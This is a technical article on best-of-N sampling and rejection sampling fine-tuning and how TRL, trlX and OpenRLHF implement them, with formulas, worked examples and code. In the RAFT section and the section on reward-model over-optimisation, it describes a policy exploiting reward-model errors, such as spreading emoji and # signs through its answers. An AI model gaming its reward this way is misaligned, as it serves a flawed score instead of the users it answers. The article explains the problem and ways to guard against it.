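# Rejection sampling and best-of-N in trlX, TRL and OpenRLHF

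## What best-of-N and rejection sampling ask of a program

A large language model writes text by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. In best-of-N sampling, a program generates N answers, or completions, to a prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling fine-tuning also trains the model on the completions that scored well, so that a single completion is more likely to be good in future. Both methods belong to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into one that answers people usefully. Three open-source libraries, TRL, trlX and OpenRLHF, each implement some part of these methods.

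The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a completion and outputs a single number. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two completions is better. Other code can also compute the score, for example by checking whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, and the term "reward function" covers both. The model that generates the completions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

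### The four steps

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes a procedure that comes down to four steps once the prompts and the reward model are in place:

1. Sample N completions for each prompt from the policy. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the draws are, has to be above zero, or all N come out the same.
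2. Score every completion with the reward function.
3. Select the completions to keep.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the completions kept.

Best-of-N sampling stops after step 3 and leaves the model as it was. For a prompt $x$ with completions $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a reward function $r$, it returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \; r(x, y_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Step 4 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same training that developers use on answers written by people. If $D$ is the set of prompt-completion pairs that survived selection, and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\phi$ gives to a token, the loss is

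$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \sum_{t} \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Minimising the loss makes each token of a kept completion more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The inner sum normally runs over the completion alone. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying the book that the usual practice is to mask the prompt tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. The reward does not appear in the formula, so completions in $D$ with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 count the same, and a rejected completion has no effect. The reward function therefore affects training only through selection, which is why the details of step 3 matter so much. One pass through the four steps is a round, and the new model can serve as the policy for another.

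Rejection sampling takes its name from an older statistical algorithm, which draws samples from an easy distribution and accepts each with a probability chosen so that the accepted samples exactly follow a harder target distribution. The language-model method also draws samples and discards some, but it selects by rank or by a cut-off, without guaranteeing that the selected samples follow a particular distribution.

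### From WebGPT to RAFT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, was an early and influential use of best-of-N. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a text-only web browser, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and returned the one their reward model ranked highest. They called this "rejection sampling (best-of-n)", although it involved no further training, and the two terms have been confused ever since. With the largest model, human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, they preferred its answers to the original model's 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-N brought no significant benefit over best-of-N alone. Part of the gap may be specific to browsing, because a model with 64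 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model then evaluates what it found with hindsight. The drawback of best-of-N is that every new question needs all 64 attempts again.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* ("reward ranked fine-tuning"), moved that computation into training. Each round samples K completions (their K is the N used here) for each prompt in a batch of 2,048, keeps the highest-scoring one per prompt, and fine-tunes the model on those for two passes. The process repeats with the improved model until the reward levels off. In effect, the model keeps learning to imitate its own best-of-N answers, which improve as it does.

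Dong and colleagues tested the RAFT loop on LLaMA-7B with a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. With K at 32, the mean reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for their baseline, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the standard online reinforcement learning algorithm of the time). Seven human judges compared the two models on 100 prompts without knowing which was which, and preferred the RAFT answer 66 times and the PPO answer 14 times. RAFT's lead narrowed to 44 to 32 against a PPO model with a weaker penalty for drifting from its starting point. The comparison was not quite even, because PPO was trained through low-rank adapters (small add-on matrices) to fit into memory, whereas RAFT updated all of the model's weights. The results show that a simple loop can compete with PPO on modest hardware, but they are weaker evidence that it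 is the better algorithm.

In an earlier version of Dong and colleagues' experiment, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to completions with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon used both throughout its answers. They noticed the problem when the selected completions became less diverse, and cleaned or deleted the affected ones before training. They could do this because step 3 outputs a plain dataset, which a person can open and read. A program that runs selection and training together without saving anything in between doesn't allow this.

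Many other groups have adopted the method. Lambert cites Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 chat models as examples, and *BrowserAgent* (2025), which applies it to models that operate a web browser, calls it "a widely adopted strategy". But Lambert also ranks it among the least documented methods in the field, with "no canonical implementation" and no agreed explanation of why it works so well. Developers have released no clear details of the fine-tuning step, and according to the lecture, nobody has published a fully open reproduction. Lambert suspects that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

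The book's companion code includes a sensible check for anyone building their own version. It runs the whole procedure on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and pairs each selection rule with a control that picks completions at random. If the reward-selected run does not beat its random control, the scores are adding nothing on those problems, and any improvement has some other cause.

### Three ways to select

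No standard defines "keep the best", so the author of a library has to decide what it means. For example, two prompts might have four completions each, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 for prompt A and 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.35 for prompt B.

| Selection rule | Kept from A | Kept from B |
|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Top two overall | 0.9 and 0.5 | none |
| Fixed threshold of 0.45 | 0.9 and 0.5 | none |

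Best-per-prompt selection keeps every prompt in the training set, even when its best completion scores poorly. Here it trains on B's 0.35 and discards A's 0.5 and 0.4. Taking the top two completions overall gives a higher average score but leaves B out of training, a bias toward easy prompts that Lambert warns about.

The threshold keeps the same two completions here, but the number it keeps depends on the scores, whereas top-two selection always returns two. A threshold of 0.25 would keep five completions, and one of 0.95 would keep none. Code that uses a threshold therefore has to handle an empty result, and the size of its training set can change when the scores do.

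Both rules that compare A with B have a deeper problem. The usual reward model learns only from pairs of completions to the same prompt, and its training loss depends only on the difference between their two scores. Adding 0.5 to all four of B's scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged, but it changes what both rules select. B's scores become 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.85, so the top two overall are now A's 0.9 and B's 0.85, and the threshold of 0.45 admits six completions, four of them from B. Best-per-prompt selection still keeps the same two completions.

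Dong and colleagues call comparing such scores across prompts meaningless, so they mainly rank within each prompt. They do allow that ranking across prompts makes better use of samples when the scores are comparable. Calling the comparison meaningless may be too strong for any particular reward model, since a single network scores all the prompts and may well learn a roughly common scale, though nothing in the training guarantees one.

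A right-or-wrong check is the clearest such case, because a score of 1 means the same thing on every prompt. A threshold then keeps the correct completions and drops the wrong ones. Best-per-prompt selection is more awkward, because it has to break ties when several completions are correct and keeps a wrong one when all N are wrong.

### Settings, cost and memory

A user of any of these programs chooses three settings: N, the threshold and the number of rounds. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used an N of 10 to 30 completions per prompt or more, commonly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. A larger N raises the expected best score, with diminishing returns. The threshold can be a fixed score or a percentile of the scores in the batch. Best-per-prompt selection needs no separate threshold, because N already fixes the share of completions kept at 1/N. The user can run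 a single round or repeat the loop until the reward stops rising, which took between 10 and 18 rounds in the RAFT experiments.

Step 1 takes most of the computing. With 1,000 prompts and N at 16, the program generates and scores 16,000 completions and, under best-per-prompt selection, trains on 1,000. Generation is also slower per token than training, because the model has to produce tokens one after another, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished completion at once. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, measured PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that generation took 80% of the time. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRLHF*, put the share at often more than 90%, as models had begun to write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

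Both figures describe online reinforcement learning, which samples from the current model and trains on those samples. Rejection sampling discards most of its samples, so generation should take at least as large a share of the running time, although neither paper measured this. The RAFT timings are consistent with that expectation. A full run took 5 hours with 8 completions per prompt and about 7 hours with 32, but the run with 32 needed fewer rounds. On average, a round took about 17 to 20 minutes with 8 completions and 35 to 42 minutes with 32, for the same number of training examples.

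Generating many completions at once is faster, but it takes GPU memory that other parts of the program also need. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter policy fill about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Training it in the common mixed-precision set-up, with gradients and the optimiser's running averages, takes around 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a large NVIDIA A100 card. The reward model needs further memory. PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a critic that predicts future reward. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, so they used one with 3 billion parameters instead.

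Rejection sampling needs only one model in memory at a time, because its steps pass only text and scores to each other. A program can load the policy, generate completions, save them to disk, and unload the policy before loading the reward model. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can therefore run the loop, but loading the models takes time in every round. Keeping them all running on separate GPUs avoids the reloading but requires more hardware and a way to coordinate it.

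### The three libraries

TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), by von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020), is the oldest of the three. The AI company Hugging Face maintains it as a general post-training library. The research group CarperAI built trlX (*Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*) for distributed reinforcement learning on larger models, with TRL as its first inspiration. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues presented it in the paper *trlX* at a conference in December 2023. Jian Hu and a team of contributors released OpenRLHF in August 2023. They built it around Ray, which schedules programs across many GPUs and machines, and vLLM, which generates text quickly.

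## TRL: a sampler that returns the best of N completions

TRL implements best-of-N as a Python class called `BestOfNSampler`. It covers the first three of the four steps and leaves any fine-tuning to the user. Hugging Face deprecated the class in TRL 0.24, in late 2025, and announced that version 0.25 would remove it, so the instructions below apply to 0.24 and earlier.

### How the sampler works

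Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling*, the documentation page for the class, lists four required inputs:

- `model` is the policy, in a TRL wrapper that adds a "value head", an output layer that serves as PPO's critic and that the sampler does not use.
- `tokenizer` converts text to tokens and back.
- `queries_to_scores` is the user's reward function, which takes a list of texts and returns a list of numbers.
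- `length_sampler` picks a maximum length for the completions.

Two optional settings control the selection. `sample_size` is N, with a default of 4, and `n_candidates` is the number of completions to return for each prompt, with a default of 1. The user then calls the `generate` method on one or more tokenised prompts. For each prompt in turn, the code:

1. repeats the prompt's tokens `sample_size` times to form a batch;
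2. generates one completion for each copy;
3. decodes the results into text;
4. passes the texts to the reward function;
5. returns the `n_candidates` texts with the highest scores.

Suppose the four completions to prompt A again score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. With the default settings, the sampler returns the 0.9 completion. With `n_candidates=2`, it returns the 0.9 and 0.5 completions. The sampler also returns prompt B's best completion, which scores 0.35, because it ranks completions only within each prompt and has no score threshold.

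The sampler also returns texts without their scores. A user who wants to drop low-scoring winners such as B's has to score them again or write a reward function that records its scores.

The Transformers library generates the completions, and it picks the most probable token at each step unless the user or the model's own settings turn sampling on. If sampling is off, the sampler returns one of four identical completions without any warning. The documentation's example settings avoid this with `do_sample=True`.

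The other mistake is in the documentation's example reward function, which takes the `score` field from a sentiment classifier. With an ordinary two-label classifier, that field holds the probability of the more likely label. A clearly negative text can therefore score 0.99, and the sampler may return it as the best.

### Passing the output to SFTTrainer

To add the fourth step, the user builds a dataset from the selected texts and gives it to `SFTTrainer`, TRL's class for supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* shows how to call the trainer with a model and a dataset. A minimal version of the whole hand-off looks like this:

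```python
best = sampler.generate(query_tensors, device=device, **gen_kwargs)

rows = [
    {"prompt": p, "completion": texts[0][len(p):]}
    for p, texts in zip(prompts, best)
]

trainer = SFTTrainer(model=model_name, train_dataset=Dataset.from_list(rows))
trainer.train()
```

The slice `[len(p):]` removes the prompt from the decoded text, since a standard generative model returns the prompt followed by the completion. With separate prompt and completion columns, `SFTTrainer` by default computes the loss on the completion alone. For another round, the user saves the trained model, loads it into the value-head wrapper and samples again.

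The documentation presents the sampler as an alternative to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and refers readers to an example that compares the two. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the example as a notebook, `best_of_n.ipynb`, that uses best-of-N alongside a model tuned with PPO. Neither page gives results. The WebGPT experiments are much stronger evidence of how the two methods compare than a demonstration notebook could be.

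### Choosing N

The benefit of a larger N follows from a short calculation. Rank all the completions that the model might give to a prompt by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume there are no ties. A single random completion has an expected rank, or quantile, of 0.5. The best of N falls below quantile $u$ only if all N completions do, which has probability $u^N$, and its expected quantile is therefore

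$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\, du = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

This is also the probability that the best of N scores higher than one new completion from the same model. The table also gives the expected gain in score, in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores. The last column is explained below.

| N | Expected quantile | Expected gain in score (standard deviations) | Largest KL divergence (nats) |
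|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 2.07 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 2.34 | 3.17 |

The compute needed to generate and score completions grows in proportion to N, but each doubling of N raises the expected score by less than the last. Going from 1 completion to 4 raises the expected score by about one standard deviation, and raising it by about one more takes another 28 completions.

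When completions are graded right or wrong, the best N depends on how hard the prompt is. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, four attempts have a 76% chance of including a correct one, and eight have a 94% chance. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is 4% with four attempts and 28% with 32, growing almost in proportion to the number of attempts. `BestOfNSampler` uses the same N for every prompt in a call, which wastes computation on the easy ones.

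A larger N also moves the output further from what the model would normally write. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Selection multiplies the probability of a completion at quantile $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$. With N at 4, the very best completion becomes four times as likely, and a median one half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected completions gives

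$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is exact when there are no ties and an upper bound otherwise.

These formulas also describe the goal of fine-tuning, since a model that perfectly imitated its own best-of-N completions would have the same distribution. Two perfect rounds with N at 4 would be equivalent to one with N at 16, but would need eight completions per prompt instead of 16. Real fine-tuning falls short because it learns from a limited set of prompts. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model to match the best-of-N distribution directly, so that users need only one completion per prompt.

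Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the best-of-N distribution is essentially what reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce if the rewards first went through a particular transformation that preserves their order. Best-of-N is therefore a reasonable target for training as well as a convenient trick.

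### When the reward model is wrong

These gains are all in the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of quality. The highest-scoring completion tends to be good, but the reward model also tends to overrate it, and a larger N creates more chances for such errors. Researchers call the result reward-model over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls.

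If one completion in 50 contains a feature that the reward model wrongly gives a very high score, the best of 4 will have that feature about 8% of the time, and the best of 32 about 48%. Training then makes the feature more common in the next round, as happened with the emoji and # signs in the RAFT experiments.

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (2026) notes earlier arguments that best-of-N gains almost as much reward as possible for a given KL divergence, but stresses that how well the method works depends critically on the quality of the reward model. The paper analyses a softer version that does not always take the top completion. A practical safeguard is to judge the selected completions by a measure other than the reward model that chose them, such as human ratings, and to stop raising N when that measure stops improving.

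Most published values of N are moderate. NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner tutorial, *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, samples 8 completions per prompt and trains on the best one. That is twice TRL's default and slightly below Lambert's reported range of 10 to 30. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it chose 8. The tutorial trains for 313 steps at a learning rate of 1e-6 and runs the policy and reward model as separate jobs, each on eight GPUs. Unlike TRL's sampler, it covers all four steps in one program.

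### GRPO and RLOO: learning from every completion

TRL's two main reinforcement learning trainers, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), also sample several completions for each prompt, but they train on the whole group. Each completion gets an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the others. Training raises the probability of completions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

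For a group of G completions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

RLOO, as Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* describes it, compares each completion with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

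In RLOO, $r_i$ also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The example below leaves out this penalty. For prompt A, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29 (dividing by G − 1, as PyTorch does by default).

| Score | Weight in best-of-4 fine-tuning | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −1.02 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.53 |
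| 0.4 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.13 |

Unlike selection, GRPO and RLOO make the 0.2 completion less likely, and RLOO also gives a winner more weight the further it scores above the other completions. Prompt B's winner, at 0.35, gets an RLOO advantage of 0.15, compared with 0.53 for prompt A's. Adding a constant to all of B's scores changes none of the advantages, so neither method needs scores to be comparable across prompts. If all the completions to a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and that prompt's scores have no effect on training.

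In these methods, a larger N gives a more accurate average to compare against, but it does not make the selection more extreme, as it does in best-of-N. Over-optimisation can still occur because the model trains against the same scores for many steps. Group sizes are similar to the values of N used in best-of-N. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which gives TRL settings for reproducing published work, uses 8 or 16 completions per prompt in most of its GRPO examples.

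Developers can also combine the methods. According to the same index, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with reinforcement learning, then used rejection sampling to collect 600,000 reasoning examples from the resulting model. It fine-tuned on those and 200,000 examples of other kinds before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

### RAFT compared with GRPO and PPO

Using every completion should be an advantage, since selection discards most of the information. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much difference it makes on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on problems from a collection of about 860,000. Both RAFT and GRPO used 1,024 prompts per iteration and four completions per prompt. They ran the experiments in verl, another open-source library, and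 tuned each method's settings separately.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieved most of the improvement and came close to PPO, but it trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on the first model and 2.5 on the second. RAFT++ also trains only on the best completions, but adds two techniques from PPO. Training updates the model several times on each batch, so the model gradually moves away from the version that generated the completions. RAFT++ reweights the tokens to correct for this and limits ("clips") the size of the correction. Reweighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT. With both, the gap to GRPO was 0.2 and 0.8 points. The results have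 no error margins, so the smaller gap may well be noise.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid loss of variety in the samples. Training only on successes concentrates probability on a few ways of solving each problem, so later samples contain fewer new ideas. A looser upper limit on the updates preserved more variety and improved the later results. This suggests that users of a selection loop should track the diversity of the samples from round to round as well as their average score.

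Their explanation of GRPO's success is less convincing. In tests on the LLaMA model, they started from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that leaving out prompts whose four answers were all wrong helped most. They concluded that GRPO works mainly because it ignores such prompts. But subtracting the group's mean has nearly the same effect, because four equal rewards all become zero. The variant that only subtracted the mean did not improve reward, so something else must be contributing.

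Two of the lead researchers, Xiong and Hanze Dong, also created RAFT. Other work is less favourable to it. The paper that introduced RLOO for language models reports in its abstract, which Hugging Face reproduces, that RLOO-type methods outperformed both PPO and RAFT in learning from human preferences. RAFT's good results on mathematics may depend partly on having a reliable way to check answers.

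### Deprecation and use

TRL had moved towards these online methods by the time it dropped the sampler. Hugging Face's *Releases*, the library's change log, lists "Deprecate `BestOfNSampler`" under version 0.24.0 without giving a reason. The same release removed TRL's closest match to the full rejection sampling loop, `IterativeSFTTrainer`, a class for alternating supervised fine-tuning with steps such as generation and filtering.

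TRL very probably removed the sampler in version 0.25.0, as scheduled. The change log for that version has an entry called "Remove deprecated", by the developer who had deprecated the sampler, though the entry does not name the class. The sampler's documentation page stayed online long afterwards and is easy to mistake for current advice. It lists 1.8.0 as the latest stable version but still describes the removal in 0.25.0 as a future event. The safe choice for running its examples is version 0.24.0 or earlier.

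Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), published a few months later, describes a general policy that suggests a likely reason. The developers decide whether a method belongs in the stable part of the library by how much work it takes to maintain and how much people use it. The sampler depended on a model wrapper designed for PPO, and version 0.26 moved PPO itself to the experimental part. The sampler also processed prompts one at a time, without the fast vLLM engine that the GRPO and RLOO trainers can use.

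There is little evidence of how many people used the sampler. TRL had 3 million downloads a month in March 2026, but that figure covers the whole library and dates from after the sampler's planned removal. Copies of the sampler's code are also poor evidence, because anyone who copies TRL gets the file automatically. In one such copy, vishaljoshi24's *trl-4-dnd*, the file is only 5.8 kilobytes. A class that small is easy to replace with a few lines of one's own code, which can also keep the scores and apply a threshold.

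## trlX: fine-tuning on completions above a rising threshold

trlX contains a trainer that runs all four steps of rejection sampling fine-tuning in one program, with a threshold that rises during training. TRL's sampler, by contrast, has no threshold and leaves the training to the user. But the trlX trainer is almost undocumented, and development of the library stopped in early 2024, so its design is probably more useful today than its code.

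### One function for three kinds of training

A trlX user starts all training with the same function, `trlx.train()`. The arguments determine the kind of training, as the examples in CarperAI's README show:

| The user supplies | trlX runs |
|---|---|
| Prompts and a reward function | Online reinforcement learning, normally PPO |
| Texts and a score for each | Offline reinforcement learning with ILQL |
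| Prompt-completion pairs without scores | Supervised fine-tuning |

ILQL (implicit language Q-learning) learns from a fixed set of scored texts and never samples new ones during training. It estimates how much reward each possible next token will lead to and uses those estimates to steer generation.

According to trlX's *API* page, the reward function receives three lists (the full texts, the prompts and the completions) and returns one number per text. trlX also passes it any extra fields attached to a prompt, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. A second function, `metric_fn`, takes the same inputs and computes other statistics on a set of evaluation prompts. Users can conveniently use it to measure quality independently of the reward model.

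### The rejection trainer

The rejection sampling trainer is a class called `AccelerateRFTTrainer`, in the file `accelerate_rft_trainer.py`. It is easy to miss. The README's table of algorithms has only PPO and ILQL, and trlX's *Trainers* page adds supervised fine-tuning but leaves this class out. The release notes collected by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, do not mention it either. The last of them covers version 0.7.0, so the trainer probably joined the main branch after that release. In outline, it works like this:

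1. Sample many completions for each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them and store them with their prompt.
3. For each prompt, set the threshold at a chosen percentile of that prompt's scores.
4. Keep the completions that reach the threshold, and remove exact duplicates.
5. Fine-tune the model on those completions.
6. Raise the percentile and repeat steps 3 to 5 on the stored completions. After a set number of these steps, go back to step 1 with the improved model.

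The loop closely resembles ReST (reinforced self-training), which Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. ReST calls the sampling stage "Grow" and each pass of filtering and training "Improve". An Improve step keeps every completion whose reward exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and the next one uses a higher $\tau$. One Grow step supplies completions for several Improve steps, which each take less compute. In machine translation experiments, the average reward rose over successive Improve steps. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since ReST also used the reward to select the training data. ReST applies the same $\tau$ to all prompts, whereas trlX computes a threshold for each one.

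Suppose a user samples 32 completions per prompt and raises the threshold from the 70th to the 95th percentile in four steps. These numbers are illustrative, and the trainer's actual defaults are in its source file. The last step reaches the 95th percentile if the code divides the range by three, the number of gaps between steps. If the code divides it by four, the number of steps, the last step stops short.

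| Step | Percentile, range divided by four | Kept of 32 | Percentile, range divided by three | Kept of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 2 | 76.25 | 8 | 78.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 6 | 86.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 88.75 | 4 | 95 | 2 |

The counts assume that all the scores differ and that the code interpolates between neighbouring scores, as NumPy's `quantile` function does by default. Because of the small difference in spacing, one schedule keeps twice as many completions as the other by the end.

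In the first schedule, the model trains on 28 examples per prompt, drawn from ten different completions. The best four appear in all four steps, the next two in three, the next two in two, and the last two in one. A rising threshold therefore gives better completions more weight, even though each step gives equal weight to all the completions it keeps. A single threshold at the 70th percentile would give all ten the same weight.

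Reusing the completions saves generation time. Havrilla and colleagues report that in PPO training, generating samples can take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass, the computation behind one training update. But by the fourth step, the model is learning from completions that an earlier version of itself wrote, so the data doesn't reflect its current mistakes and improvements. Taking more steps per round saves computation but makes the data more outdated.

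### Building the loop by hand

A user can build the same loop from trlX's supervised trainer and a short selection function, which also makes the data easier to inspect. According to trlX's *Configs* page, only the PPO trainer uses the setting that saves generated texts to disk. The version below could write the selected pairs to a file before each training step.

```python
def select(scored, q):
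    # scored: {prompt: [(completion, score), ...]}
    kept = set()                      # a set drops exact duplicates
    for prompt, pairs in scored.items():
        cutoff = np.quantile([s for _, s in pairs], q)
        kept |= {(prompt, text) for text, s in pairs if s >= cutoff}
    return [list(pair) for pair in kept]

for r in range(n_rounds):
    scored = sample_and_score(config.model.model_path, prompts, n=32)
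    for step, q in enumerate([0.70, 0.78, 0.87, 0.95]):
        trainer = trlx.train(config=config, samples=select(scored, q))
        config.model.model_path = f"ckpts/round{r}_step{step}"
        trainer.save_pretrained(config.model.model_path)
```

Here `config` is a supervised fine-tuning configuration that initially points to the starting model. The user must write `sample_and_score`, which generates completions with sampling turned on and passes them to the reward function. A trlX trainer has `generate()` and `decode()` methods for producing completions, but `trlx.train()` returns the trainer only after training finishes, so the first batch must be generated another way, such as with the Transformers library.

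This version discards the old completions at the start of each round. If it kept them, the new completions would be ranked against older, mostly weaker ones. More of the new ones would pass, so the same percentile would be a looser test of the current model.

Removing duplicates matters most for short answers. If 12 of the 32 completions are the same high-scoring sentence, all 12 pass the threshold, and without this step the model would train on that sentence 12 times. Exact matching doesn't catch near-copies, such as two answers that differ by a comma.

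### Choosing the threshold

Setting the threshold at a percentile of each prompt's scores always leaves something to train on, because the best completion can never fall below it. It also avoids comparing scores across prompts. But it keeps the same share of completions whether they are good or bad, so if all 32 answers to a question are wrong, the highest-scoring ones still enter the training set.

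A fixed threshold across all prompts can reject every answer to a question the model can't handle, but it requires scores to be comparable across prompts. It also becomes less selective as the model improves. For example, only a tenth of the completions may reach the threshold in the first round, but half may reach it by the fifth. The user then has to raise the threshold by hand or accept a larger, less selective training set.

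The two kinds of rule can also be combined. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws 16 completions per prompt, takes the best one, and keeps it only if it exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, the earlier two-prompt example would yield A's 0.9 and nothing from B. This removes the weak winners that best-per-prompt selection lets through, but it also drops the hardest prompts.

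*EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains an agent to search the web, uses a fixed threshold as the first of three filters. It alternates reinforcement learning with rejection sampling fine-tuning:

- The first filter drops all attempts below the reward threshold.
- For each question, the second keeps the attempt that used the search tools most.
- The third pools attempts from the current and previous iterations and selects those with the most tool calls.

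The model then trains on the result before the next stage of reinforcement learning. Once an attempt has passed the first filter, its reward no longer affects whether it is kept. The later filters favour long searches, which may teach the agent to search thoroughly or to make unnecessary calls. *EvolveSearch* deliberately puts the quantity of data ahead of its quality, but it doesn't compare reward thresholds, so it offers little help in choosing one.

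A stricter threshold raises the average score of the training examples but leaves fewer of them. If scores are ranked from 0 to 1 as before, the best of 32 completions has an expected quantile of 0.97. The average is 0.92 for the best four and 0.83 for the best ten. Keeping the best four instead of only the best one lowers the average by about five percentile points but gives four times as many training examples from the same samples. This is often worthwhile, especially when prompts are scarce or the reward model can't reliably rank the top few. Keeping several completions per prompt should also slow the loss of variety that Xiong and colleagues saw in RAFT++, though they did not test this.

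*West-of-N* (2024) notes that some implementations sample completions with a probability proportional to their reward instead of using a hard cut-off. For prompt A's scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the probabilities would be 10%, 25%, 45% and 20%. This preserves more variety, but it needs rewards that are never negative and have a meaningful zero, and the usual reward model guarantees neither property.

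#### Rewards of 0 or 1

Percentile thresholds can fail badly when the reward only marks completions as right or wrong. The next table shows the results of applying the `select` function above to 32 different completions at the 70th percentile.

| Correct completions | Threshold | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All 32, all wrong |
| 4 | 0 | All 32, including 28 wrong |
| 9 | 0 | All 32, including 23 wrong |
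| 10 | 0.7 | The 10 correct ones |
| 20 | 1 | The 20 correct ones |

When a prompt has fewer than ten correct answers, the 70th percentile of its scores is zero, so every completion meets the threshold. The function then includes wrong answers in the training data for the hardest prompts. At the 95th percentile, this happens only when there is at most one correct answer. Changing "at least" to "more than" fixes the problem for hard prompts but rejects every completion for easy ones, where the threshold is 1 and no score can exceed it.

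When rewards are either 0 or 1, the simplest solution is a fixed threshold of 0.5. Raising it has no effect, because any threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same completions. The four training steps become four passes over the same data, so it may be better to sample again sooner. Easy prompts can also dominate the training set, because a prompt with 30 correct answers contributes 15 times as many examples as one with two. Capping the number of completions kept per prompt prevents this.

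### What researchers trained with trlX

The published experiments with trlX tested PPO and ILQL but not rejection sampling. Havrilla and colleagues trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on two standard tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering people helpfully in dialogue. They compared both algorithms with supervised fine-tuning by having human judges choose between the outputs. In summarisation, judges preferred the PPO models to supervised models of the same size more than 70% of the time at the two largest sizes. In dialogue, both PPO and ILQL won at least 60% of comparisons at every size. ILQL did slightly worse than PPO in summarisation but needed much less computing.

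ILQL worked better with rewards of +1 for the preferred response in each pair and −1 for the other than with scores from a reward model. The best reward model for dialogue agreed with the human choice only 72% of the time on held-out pairs, and the researchers suspect that its errors added noise. Small differences between scores are therefore not always worth preserving, which is one reason to use a moderate threshold rather than always take the single best completion.

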